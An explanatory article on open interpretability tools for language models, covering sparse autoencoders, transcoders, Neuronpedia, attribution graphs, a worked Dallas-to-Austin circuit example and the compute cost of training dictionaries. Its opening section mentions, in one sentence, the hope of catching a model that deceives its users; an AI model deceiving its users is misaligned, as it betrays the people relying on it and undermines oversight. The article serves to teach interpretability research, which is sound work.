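# Open interpretability tools and independent alignment research

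## What is released when interpretability work is made open?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies a trained neural network's internal computations to explain how it arrives at its output. Language models learn from text, and engineers don't write the rules they follow. Someone with a copy of a model can see every calculation it performs without knowing what those calculations mean. Safety researchers hope that understanding them better would help debug strange behaviour or catch a model that deceives its users.

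Much interpretability work began inside the few companies that build the largest models. Those companies, along with universities, nonprofits and volunteers, have since published a growing number of interpretability artifacts, meaning anything released so that others can study a model's internals. Whether people outside the companies can use these artifacts to do their own research depends on what the artifacts contain and on who counts as an outsider.

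### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, a set of simple units called neurons that computes new values from the vector's current contents. Both add their results to the vector, which is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into a probability for every possible next token. The vector for a given token at a given layer is an activation. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that much of the field still experiments on, has 12 layers and a residual stream 768 numbers wide.

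The obvious way to read a network is one neuron at a time. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this with the image classifier InceptionV1 in *Zoom In*, and it often worked. They found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle. As they rotated an image, one neuron's response weakened and the response of the next neuron in the family strengthened. They understood these neurons well enough to rebuild the detector by setting its weights by hand. But the same network also had a neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons, called polysemantic, also make the connections between neurons harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations.

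Language models are worse in this respect. The Anthropic paper *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Suppose a network represents each concept as a direction in activation space, called a feature. A space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent many more features than the space has dimensions. The features interfere with one another somewhat, but the interference is low when few are active at once. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store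 five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposed pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far this carries over to real networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still gives this explanation, but cautions that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions than rare ones.

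Bricken and colleagues tried to train models whose neurons don't mix concepts, but gave up. They explain the failure with the example of a single on-off neuron and four equally likely concepts, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the average prediction error is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two, the error falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training for accurate prediction thus favors a neuron that mixes concepts, even where superposition is impossible. Researchers therefore decompose a model's activations after training instead. The decomposition is a separate file, so its makers can publish or withhold it independently of the model.

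### The sparse autoencoder

The standard tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), or dictionary: a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a long list. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a paper on Google DeepMind's public dictionaries, define it in two lines. For an activation x,

f = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

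The encoder matrix W_enc compares x with every feature on the list, b_enc shifts the results, and the function σ sets weak or negative matches to zero. What is left is the code f, one number per feature, nearly all of them zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its number in f, adds everything up together with a constant b_dec, and so produces x̂, the reconstruction. Training adjusts the matrices to make this quantity small:

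loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second counts the active features, and λ sets the price of each.

As a toy example, suppose activations consist of only two numbers but represent three concepts: French, cooking and computer code. The directions for these concepts are as far apart as possible when they are separated by 120 degrees, with French at (1, 0), cooking at (−0.5, 0.87) and code at (−0.5, −0.87). At strength 2, French text gives the activation (2, 0), a recipe gives (−1, 1.73) and a program gives (−1, −1.73). The first number is −1 for both the recipe and the program, so someone looking only at that number couldn't tell them apart, which is an example of polysemanticity.

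If the dictionary has these three directions in both its encoder and its decoder, no biases, and a σ that zeroes negative numbers, the comparisons for the French text come out at 2, −1 and −1, and the code is (2, 0, 0). The reconstruction is exact, and with λ at 0.1 the loss is 0.1. The code (3, 1, 1) would also rebuild the activation exactly, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out, but its three active features would raise the loss to 0.3. Without the counting term, both codes would have the same loss, and nothing would favour the more readable (2, 0, 0).

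The dictionary reconstructs a French recipe less accurately. French and cooking at strength 2 each add up to (1, 1.73). The comparisons give 1, 1 and −2, so the code is (1, 1, 0), and the reconstruction (0.5, 0.87) has the right direction but half the correct length. The loss rises to 1.2, nearly all of it from reconstruction error. The dictionary identifies both concepts but underestimates their strengths, because their directions partly cancel each other. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the directions interfere less.

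Working dictionaries differ mainly in σ and in the penalty. Bricken and colleagues penalised the sum of the feature strengths instead of the number of active features, because the sum is easier to optimise. Lieberum and colleagues used JumpReLU, a function that zeroes everything below a learned threshold and leaves the rest unchanged, so that deciding whether a feature is present interferes less with estimating its strength. In the Anthropic paper, the method decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features. According to Anthropic's own summary, a human evaluator who did not know which were features and which were neurons rated the features much more interpretable.

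An SAE learns its features without labels. People or language models add the labels later, after reading the passages on which each feature fires. The announcement of Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) shows one feature that fires on "hot cakes" and "knock their socks off", and describes it as "apparently related to idioms". The "apparently" is warranted because the label is inferred from such examples. Lieberum and colleagues call the learned direction a "latent" to distinguish it from whatever concept the model may really use. They also note that the field has no agreed measure of a good dictionary, so people who download one have no standard way to judge its quality.

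### Five kinds of release

Model weights matter most, because outsiders cannot compute a model's activations without them. An open-weight model is a model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so outsiders don't have to train their own.

Releasing trained dictionaries saves other researchers the next most expensive step, which is training them. Each dictionary applies to only one place in one model, so covering a whole model takes many of them, and few people outside industry could afford to train a full set for a sizeable model.

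Feature browsers are websites that let visitors inspect a model's features without computing anything themselves. An early one, OpenAI's *Microscope*, showed images of what activates each neuron in several well-known image models. According to OpenAI, producing these images for a whole network can take hundreds of GPU hours, and having them ready cut the time to inspect a neuron from minutes to seconds. Each neuron also had its own link, so readers could check a claim that it was, for example, a "car detector". Neuronpedia, a later site for language models, also lets visitors enter their own text to see whether a feature activates. It offers this because, according to *Announcing Neuronpedia*, the passages that activate a feature most strongly can mislead people about what it responds to.

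Code libraries save researchers from having to build their own tools. TransformerLens, written by the researcher Neel Nanda, loads an open model, records any activation inside it, and lets the user edit or replace that activation while the model runs. With it, a student with a laptop and a free evening can run experiments without the engineering colleagues that a company's interpretability team has.

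Teaching material is the easiest to publish, but its value is the hardest to assess. It includes tutorials, exercises, and practical advice that people otherwise get from colleagues in the same office, such as how to start a training run, which warning signs to look for, and which metrics can make a bad dictionary look good. It can replace part of an apprenticeship, though not a supervisor's judgement about which problems are worth the time.

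### The history to 2024

The online journal Distill published *Zoom In* in March 2020 as the first in a series of articles on "circuits", small groups of connected features that carry out a recognisable step of computation. Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, invited readers to join the project in an open Slack channel. The following month, OpenAI released Microscope, which, like the circuits articles, dealt with image models (InfoQ, 2020).

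Public tools for language models came more slowly. Anthropic had a good in-house tool called Garcon, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described. Nanda then left the company, tried to do research alone, and got "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". In response, Nanda created TransformerLens, the best-known open library in the field, and credits Garcon as the inspiration for its core features. By February 2023, the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2023) was introducing Nanda as an independent researcher who made resources for newcomers.

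In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published a dictionary learning paper with a public browser for its one-layer model. They acknowledge other groups that were trying sparse autoencoders at the same time, so the method did not come from Anthropic alone. Nanda soon published *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, with training code, trained weights and a notebook tutorial. Samuel Marks and Aaron Mueller released dictionaries for Pythia-70m, a very small open model, in *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*.

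In February 2024, Joseph Bloom released the first set of sparse autoencoders to cover every layer of GPT-2 small's residual stream, described in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. The set had 12 dictionaries of about 25,000 features each. To test them, Bloom replaced the model's activations with the dictionaries' reconstructions, one layer at a time. Next-token prediction loss rose from about 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer. A companion project from the same training programme, *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*, covered the attention blocks.

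Bloom's post also shows why releasing code matters. Bloom had credited much of a speed-up in training to "ghost gradients", a trick for reviving features that never fire. Within a day of publication, someone pointed out an error in the code. Bloom reran the comparison and found that the trick had not been working as intended, and that using fewer features explained part of the result. The dictionaries themselves were still good. Readers could not have found the mistake from the post's tables alone.

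Research groups have continued to use GPT-2 small as a common test model. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists later releases from Apollo Research and OpenAI, and its newest entries date from November 2026.

### Features on display and features to use

In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues described dictionaries of up to 34 million features for Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Readers could click through to sample passages for features such as the Golden Gate Bridge, but could not download the model, which Templeton and colleagues call proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons". The paper also omits the model's size and the units on some plots.

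This openness was limited. A visitor could judge whether a label fitted the passages on the screen, but could not test the feature on a new sentence or switch it off to see what changed. The paper also reports an unfavorable result that outsiders could not check: about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

A few weeks later, OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* (2024) did both. It came with a viewer for features from a dictionary of 16 million for GPT-4, whose weights were private, and a full set of downloadable dictionaries, with code, for GPT-2 small. OpenAI reported that running GPT-4 on the dictionary's reconstructions made it perform like a model trained with roughly a tenth of the compute. Only OpenAI could investigate this serious loss. The equivalent loss in GPT-2 small was open to anyone to study, but that model can do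 very little that a safety researcher worries about.

Google DeepMind responded that July by publishing dictionaries for Gemma 2, a much more capable family of open-weight models. Lieberum and colleagues explained that earlier large dictionaries were trained on proprietary models, which made it harder for the wider community to build on them.

### Who counts as independent

For the evidence on open tools, "independent researcher" means anyone not employed by a frontier AI laboratory. Some are unaffiliated and live on savings, a grant or another job. Others work at universities and nonprofits, where they have salaries, colleagues and sometimes a computing cluster. Laboratory-linked fellows also count; they are paid by a laboratory or supervised by its staff but don't have a regular job there.

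Bloom's case shows how easily the last group blends into the first. *Announcing Neuronpedia* describes Bloom as an "Independent Researcher" and, a few lines later, as a participant under Nanda in MATS, a mentoring programme for newcomers to alignment research. Nanda and Bloom's second mentor, Arthur Conmy, both worked at Google DeepMind by then. Outside donors funded the GPT-2 dictionaries, so a list of "independent contributions" could include or omit the field's best-known early dictionaries with equal justification, depending on whether independence refers to funding or supervision.

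Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for drawing attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influenced one another as a model produced an output. Participants in Anthropic's own fellowship led the project, in collaboration with Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia. This could count as outsiders building tools or as a laboratory publishing its method with junior help. If fellows are outsiders, open artifacts look like the start of a research community that can produce its own tools, but if they belong with the laboratories, much of the same output reflects the laboratories' mentoring and might shrink without it.

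The field is so small that how a single cohort of fellows is counted could noticeably change the outsiders' share. In *Open Roles in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah, Carter and colleagues (2024) guessed in April 2024 that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in the world, and Anthropic's team had 17 people. Joint authorship also makes it harder to separate insiders from outsiders. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), who reviewed the field in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, include staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as people from universities, nonprofits and MATS.

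People also change groups, so the fairest rule is probably to classify work by the person's position when they did it. TransformerLens then counts as the work of an unaffiliated researcher, even though Nanda had learned what such a tool should do while working at Anthropic.

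## What can an outsider do with these tools, step by step?

For a few small models, anyone with a web browser can form a guess about the model's internals and test it with an experiment, without writing code or training anything. Larger models and larger experiments need a programming notebook or a graphics processor (GPU). In both cases, someone must already have trained and published dictionaries for the model.

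### The main releases

Google DeepMind has published the broadest sets of dictionaries. In 2024 Lieberum and colleagues released dictionaries for every layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and for selected layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Most of these describe base models, which only continue a text. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, including the chat version of each.

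| Release | Maker | Date | Models covered | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind | 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; parts of 27B | SAEs, plus transcoders for 2B |
| Llama Scope | OpenMOSS team, Fudan University | 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B; later a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model | SAEs |
| circuit-tracer | Anthropic fellows, with Decode Research | May 2025 | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B; later Qwen3, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 | Code for attribution graphs, plus transcoders |
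| EleutherAI's tools | EleutherAI, a nonprofit | By August 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | An SAE, plus code for training cross-layer transcoders on modest GPUs |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | SAEs, transcoders and multi-layer dictionaries |

Individuals and smaller companies fill some of the gaps. In late November 2026, Neuronpedia's front page also listed dictionaries for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 by David Chanin, for gpt-oss by Andy Arditi, and for Llama 3.3 70B by the company Goodfire. Some of these releases have one dictionary for one layer, which is enough to look for a concept but not to follow a computation through the model.

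Licences rarely prevent outsiders from using these tools. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper on the newer Google set, releases the weights under CC-BY-4.0, which lets people reuse and change them if they give credit. Decode releases Neuronpedia's code and data under the equally permissive MIT licence.

A newcomer to Gemma Scope 2 first has to choose among many SAEs for the same model. For every layer, McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention output, the perceptron output and the residual stream, with about 16,000 or 256,000 features each. At four layers, roughly 25, 50, 65 and 85% of the way through the model, they offer more sizes, up to a million features for the residual stream. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* model card recommends 64,000 or 256,000 features and a medium setting, in which 30 to 60 features are active at a time, unless the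 user wants to trace a whole circuit. The card's sample code for the 4B chat model will probably fail, because it loads layer 12 from the four-layer set, which contains only layers 9, 17, 22 and 29.

### Thresholds, transcoders and multi-layer dictionaries

The JumpReLU function in the Gemma Scope dictionaries has a separate learned threshold for each feature and zeroes any match below it. Suppose genuine matches for a feature are near 2, while overlap with other features produces stray matches near 0.3. The older ReLU zeroes only negative numbers, so it keeps the stray matches. Training could remove them by lowering every match by 0.5, but a genuine match would then shrink to 1.5. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 zeroes the stray match and leaves the genuine one at 2.

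The threshold is hard to train because a small change in it usually switches no feature on or off, so gradient descent gets no signal. McDougall and colleagues instead use an approximate gradient based on matches very close to the threshold. They also penalise the squared difference between the number of active features and a target, rather than adding a fixed penalty for each active feature, which lets them produce dictionaries at chosen levels of sparsity. A reading of zero doesn't prove that a feature's direction is absent, because it may be present too weakly to pass the threshold.

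An SAE describes what an activation contains at one point in the model. It doesn't show how one layer's features produce the next layer's, because the multilayer perceptron between them mixes its inputs in a nonlinear way. A transcoder imitates that perceptron. It has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but instead of rebuilding its input x it learns to produce a prediction ŷ of the perceptron's output:

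loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖², plus a penalty for active features

Each transcoder feature detects one direction in the residual stream and adds another. If the user holds the model's attention fixed, a feature's direct effect on a later one is its strength multiplied by how closely the direction it adds matches the direction the later one detects. For example, a feature with a strength of 3 and a match of 0.5 contributes 1.5 to the later feature's input. Attribution graphs consist of such contributions.

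Part of what a perceptron does is close to a plain matrix multiplication, and a transcoder can waste features on imitating it. A skip-transcoder adds a term W_skip·x to the prediction to handle this part. McDougall and colleagues found that the extra term improved reconstruction for the same number of active features. But the matrix has no features, so the part of the computation it handles has no feature descriptions.

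Models also seem to spread some features over several layers. If so, separate dictionaries for each layer contain near-copies of the same feature. Multi-layer dictionaries are meant to merge these copies. A crosscoder learns one list of features for several layers at once. In Google's version, each feature detects its pattern at one layer and helps to reconstruct that layer and later ones, so it can't use information from later layers to explain earlier ones. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature similarly takes its input at one layer and contributes to the perceptron outputs of that layer and all later ones. In McDougall and colleagues' test on one prompt, CLTs needed fewer features than ordinary transcoders to account for the same share of the influence on the output. But the number of parameters in a CLT grows with the square of the number of layers, and Google released CLTs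 only for the 270M and 1B models.

### Neuronpedia and the code libraries

Most newcomers can first explore these dictionaries on Neuronpedia. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, built the site in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small, using data and code from OpenAI. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that it soon became a pixel-art role-playing game in which players wrote explanations of neurons. They submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. Language models did the scoring, so the result depends on their judgement as well as the players' insight.

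Lin had hoped to use the explanations to train models that explain neurons, but decided that the game served only one narrow research question. In early 2024, under Joseph Bloom's direction, Neuronpedia dropped the game and shifted to supporting researchers who worked with sparse autoencoders. It also opened an API, which lets other people's programs use the site.

On 31 March 2025, Lin published the site's code and more than four terabytes of its data. The data covered 11 models and included over 60 million features and other directions, over 50 million descriptions and over 3 billion recorded activations. Researchers can now run a private copy with their own models and dictionaries, so they don't have to show unfinished work or depend on one small team's servers.

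The site has since grown well beyond SAEs. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) announced pages for more than 64 million Gemma Scope 2 features in January 2026, though some descriptions were still missing. Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, records the addition of natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into English, in May; HeadVis, a browser for more than 36,000 attention heads, in June; and the Jacobian lens, which lists words a model is disposed to output, in July. By November the site had also returned to its original subject, individual neurons, with pages for 8.6 million of them.

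Since August 2026, Neuronpedia has run on interp-engine, a program that reads or changes a model's activations while the model generates text. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026), the post that announced it, lists speed and uniformity as its main advantages. Its 34 standard access points have the same names in every supported model, so an experiment on one model needs less rewriting for another. On the large model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Lin measured more than 40 times the throughput of Transformers, the usual library for running open models. In a demonstration with the Jacobian lens, the gain was about sevenfold. Lin's team also compared interp-engine's outputs with those of other engines on more than 50 models and found errors in some of the others. Lin credits interp-engine with higher usage limits and larger models on the Neuronpedia website.

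People who write code usually load dictionaries through SAELens, Decode's library for training and using them. After installing it with one line, a user can load a Gemma Scope dictionary with three or four lines of Python. In April 2026, according to Neuronpedia, Chanin added a test set of about 16,000 artificial features. Because the true directions of these features are known, a user can check how many a training method recovers, which nobody can do with a real language model.

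### How a feature gets its description

Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so language models write most of the descriptions from passages on which the features fire. McDougall and colleagues also show the model passages on which the feature does not fire. They score each description by how accurately a model can use it to pick out, from a shuffled list, the passages that make the feature fire.

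The choice of passages matters both for describing a feature and for testing the description. If a feature's ten strongest passages all concern Dallas but its weaker ones mention cities all over America, a model shown only the strongest will write "Dallas", and a test that uses only the strongest will confirm it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a more careful routine. The describing model gets up to ten of the strongest passages and five from each quarter of the feature's range of strengths. The test uses up to 50 passages where the feature fires, spread over that range, and 50 random ones where it doesn't. In a harder version, the passages where the feature is silent come from places where a similar feature fires. Two language models from different companies write the descriptions and grade each other's.

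Even a wide sample can fail to show what a feature does if the feature helps predict the next word. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, gives the example of a Gemma feature that Neuronpedia's older method labeled "citation numbers". Every token that followed its strongest activations was an "8". A new method, which also uses the following tokens and the tokens a feature makes more likely, labeled it "say 8". Lin warns that the new method may be worse at patterns that span longer texts.

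A description can also be true of a feature without distinguishing it from others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features labelled by human experts and found that 82.1% shared their label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone appeared on 101 features across 18 layers. The usual score can't detect this, because it measures how well "plural nouns" predicts when one feature fires, whether or not the phrase predicts the other hundred equally well. McCann, an independent researcher, proposes testing whether a description can separate a feature's passages from those of its closest neighbours, which takes about 32 times the usual number of queries. The 82.1% is probably too high for a typical dictionary. Repeated labels were to be expected here because the labels cover two models and many layers, and come from a project on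 particular circuits, many of them grammatical.

Another difficulty is that language models both write and grade the descriptions, with little human checking. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual tool for adding human review. It compares descriptions from three language models, with three scores for each, and suggests which features a person should inspect. The user then sorts failures by cause, which can't be determined from a single low score. If a description misses a word ending or topic that the passages share, a better prompt could help. If the feature fires on unrelated passages, or two features split one concept arbitrarily, the fault is in the dictionary and rewording the description won't fix it.

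### A worked example: Dallas, Texas, Austin

Given the words "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", Gemma 2 2B answers "Austin". It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then find the capital of Texas, or it might have learned that Dallas and Austin go together. Anthropic's researchers had found an intermediate Texas step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which outsiders can't download. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on Gemma in *circuit-tracer*, and anyone can now repeat theirs.

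The hardware an outsider needs depends on the tool and the size of the model. Neuronpedia needs only a browser. Google Colab, a free notebook service, provides a GPU with 15 GB of memory, enough to run *circuit-tracer* on Gemma 2 2B. For larger models, Hanna and colleagues recommend up to 40 GB. They tested the library on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The 2026 README for *circuit-tracer* also lists transcoders for Gemma 3 models up to 27B, but these need a slower, experimental version of the software.

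### Finding and reading a feature

Neuronpedia offers two kinds of search, and neither needs code. A visitor can type "Texas" and get features whose descriptions are close in meaning, or enter the Dallas sentence and see which features fire most strongly on it. The first method depends on the quality of the descriptions. The second doesn't, but it also returns features that respond to punctuation, sentence openings or anything else in the text.

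In the annotated graph that Hanna and colleagues shared on Neuronpedia, the group labelled "Texas" contains six features, in layers 4, 7, 14, 16, 19 and 20. A visitor who uses either search may wrongly think there is only one. Labels also vary. Neuronpedia's old method described feature 5943 in layer 21 of the same graph as a mixture of locations, political words and code. The new method calls it "cities", and Hanna and colleagues put it in a group named "capital cities / say a capital city". Someone searching for "capital" under the old description could easily have missed it.

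The feature's page, or dashboard, shows the passages that activate it most, how often it fires, and which next tokens it makes more or less likely. For example, Neuronpedia's page for one Gemma 3 feature describes it as "documentation links and related topics". The feature fires on 0.006% of tokens. It makes "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation" more likely, and "documentation" itself less likely, so the description fits the text that activates the feature better than the tokens the feature promotes.

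A careful reader looks at weaker passages as well as the strongest. Circuit-tracer's format groups passages into bands by strength and shows random examples from each, so the reader can easily spot a description that fits only the top band. A researcher can read a few dozen features this way in a browser, though it takes time. To sort thousands, they can download the data and process it in a free notebook, since no model has to run.

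### Testing it on new text

*Announcing Neuronpedia* demonstrates the test box on a feature's dashboard with what appears to be a Star Wars feature in GPT-2 small. The feature fires on the names in a new sentence about Obi-Wan and Palpatine. For a suspected Texas feature, useful tests would include Houston and San Antonio, a Spanish sentence about Texas, and near misses such as Oklahoma or a cowboy film set in Wyoming. If the feature fires on the near misses, it may represent the American Southwest or cowboys instead.

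Most people test whether a feature fires on text it shouldn't, but it is easier to overlook when a feature fails to fire on text that fits its description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this on a Gemma Scope dictionary of a million features. They showed a language model 15 short passages that activated a feature, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages also activated it. Of 1,347 features with excellent description scores, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages and 23 on at most a fifth.

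To check that the new passages weren't just poor imitations, Tian and colleagues asked people to compare some of the failures with the originals, without telling them which were which. The raters found 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the examples, against 83% of real activating passages. The problem affects a minority of well-described features, about 6% by the looser measure. However, they tested only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they had sampled, having excluded rare features and those that stopped firing when they shortened the passages. The rate among the excluded features could be higher.

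If a feature described as "harmful requests" does not activate on a new prompt, the prompt may still be harmful. An outsider can try a few sentences on one feature in a browser. Repeating Tian and colleagues' test takes a notebook and paid access to a language model, and doing it for whole dictionaries takes a GPU.

### Steering

So far the evidence is only correlation: the feature fires when the text is about Texas. Steering changes the feature and observes the result. In Neuronpedia's *Steering* guide, the visitor picks a model, adds a feature, sets its strength with a slider and sends a message. The normal and steered answers appear side by side. The default method adds the feature's direction d, multiplied by a strength s, to the activation x:

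x′ = x + s·d

It pushes the other way when s is negative. Chance differences between two answers can look like effects of steering, so it helps to set the temperature to 0, which makes the model always pick the most likely token, or to reuse the same random seed.

The toy dictionary with French, cooking and code shows one way steering misleads. French text at strength 2 has the activation (2, 0). Adding the cooking direction at strength 3 gives (0.5, 2.6). Cooking now measures 2 in the dictionary, but French has fallen from 2 to 0.5, although only cooking was steered. This happens because the two directions aren't perpendicular, so adding one also changes the measured strength of the other. In a real model, steering one feature may change many others in this way, usually by less, and the visible change in the answer could come from any of them.

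Successful steering also shows only that a direction can influence the output. A model pushed hard towards Texas will talk about Texas whether or not it normally uses that direction to answer the Dallas question, so the investigator still has to find out whether it does.

None of this requires code if Neuronpedia hosts the model. A short script can send the same requests through the API, up to 240 an hour, which is enough to try 20 steering strengths with 12 random seeds each. Anyone who needs more requests, or wants to steer a model the site doesn't host, has to run the model in a notebook or on their own GPU.

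### Building an attribution graph

To see which features contributed to "Austin", the visitor types the Dallas sentence into Neuronpedia, clicks a button and gets an attribution graph within seconds. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic devised the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They replace the model's multilayer perceptrons with transcoders and then hold the attention patterns fixed, so that they can calculate the exact direct effect of any feature on any later one.

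The circuit-tracer library works backwards from the most likely next tokens. It takes the top ten, or fewer if fewer make up 95% of the probability, and calculates how much each input word and active feature contributed to each later feature and to the answer. The resulting full graph is too dense to read, so the program removes nodes and connections with little influence. The user then reads the remaining features, pins the interesting ones and combines those with similar roles into groups called supernodes. In the Dallas graph, these include "capital", "state", "Texas" and the group for capital cities.

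The graph has two known limitations. First, it treats attention as fixed, so it can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why the model attended to "Dallas". In April 2026, Fudan's OpenMOSS team released graphs that include attention. Second, the transcoders imitate the perceptrons imperfectly, and whatever they fail to reproduce appears in "error nodes", which have no description. If much of the influence comes from error nodes, the readable part of the graph may leave out the mechanism that matters.

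Grouping is the step that the investigator's expectations can most easily influence. Someone who expects a Texas step will look for features to put in a Texas group, and among hundreds of candidates will probably find some. Automation can at least apply the same procedure to many prompts. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* (ICML 2026) describes a pipeline in which language models do the grouping. The pipeline found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one. However, these questions are the field's standard example, and the expected answer is known in advance. In the same paper, the pipeline also annotated 200 graphs of Wikipedia text, where the behaviour is less familiar, to pick out those that deserve a person's attention.

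A visitor to Neuronpedia can build graphs for a handful of models without writing code, but prompt length is limited. When Neuronpedia added graphs for the 4B Qwen3 model in August 2025, prompts could have at most 64 tokens. Gemma 2 2B also runs in the free notebook. Longer prompts and larger models need a bigger GPU, because the number of active features grows with every token.

### Checking the guess by intervention

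The graph suggests a chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin. If that is right, changing the Texas features should change the capital the model names. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) shows how to test this on Neuronpedia by steering groups of features directly in the graph. The model answered "Texas" when the "capital" group was suppressed, and "Albany", the capital of New York, when the "Texas" group was suppressed. The two results are more informative together than either would be alone, because general damage to the model would not explain why each change removed only the expected part of the answer.

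Hanna and colleagues also replaced Texas with California. They ran a similar sentence about Oakland to find California features. Then, in the Dallas sentence, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original strength, in layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.44 to 0.09, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 0.30. The same experiment runs in a free notebook with a few lines of code. The library can also steer whole passages. When Hanna and colleagues suppressed Spanish features in a sentence about Michael Jordan, the model continued it in English.

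Lin calls such results "pretty strong evidence", though not proof, which seems fair. They strongly suggest that the Texas features play a part, but don't show that the model always relies on them. The remaining 0.09 for Austin could mean that some Texas features were not suppressed, or that Gemma also has a direct association between Dallas and Austin. A feature at ten times its normal strength may also put the model into a state that ordinary text never produces. An investigator can reduce these doubts by trying smaller changes, applying equally strong changes to unrelated features, and repeating the test with other cities. The browser is enough for the first few attempts, but a systematic comparison needs a script.

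Even then, each graph explains only one prediction on one prompt. Hanna and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how to combine many graphs into one account of how a model performs a task. Someone who finds the Texas step for Dallas and the California step for Oakland has two well-supported examples, but still has to find out whether Gemma handles all fifty states that way.

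## What do the tools cost to build and to use?

A visitor to Neuronpedia can repeat the Dallas experiment for free because Google has already trained the dictionaries and Neuronpedia pays to run the model. Researchers who want to study another model, or a part of Gemma without a dictionary, have to pay to run the model, train a dictionary on its activations, and apply the finished dictionary to new text.

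### One small dictionary

Gemma 2 2B makes a good worked example because Lieberum and colleagues published most of the inputs. The model's activations are 2,304 numbers wide. Google trained its smallest dictionaries, with 16,384 features, on 4 billion tokens, and stored each number at 32-bit precision, which takes four bytes. For one place in the model, that comes to

2,304 numbers × 4 bytes × 4 billion tokens ≈ 37 terabytes

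At two bytes per number, it would take up about 18 terabytes. The finished dictionary's encoder and decoder have 2,304 × 16,384 weights each, about 75 million in total. They take up 0.3 gigabytes, which fits easily on a laptop.

As a rule of thumb, a language model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to process a token, and training a network takes about six per parameter per token. Gemma 2 2B has 2.6 billion parameters.

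| Task | Operations | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Run Gemma 2 2B on 4 billion tokens | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | 37 TB of activations, if saved |
| Train one 16,384-feature dictionary on them | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 0.3 GB |
| Run the model on a 1,000-token document | 5.2 × 10¹² | 5.2 GB of model weights at two bytes each |
| Apply the dictionary to that document | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 0.3 GB |

Collecting the activations takes over ten times as much computation as training the dictionary. A GPU that sustains 200 trillion operations per second, which recent data-centre chips can do, would finish both jobs in about 31 hours. Someone who can rent a GPU for a weekend can afford to build one small dictionary, provided the first attempt works. People who download the dictionary skip both jobs, and nearly all the computation they still need goes into running the model.

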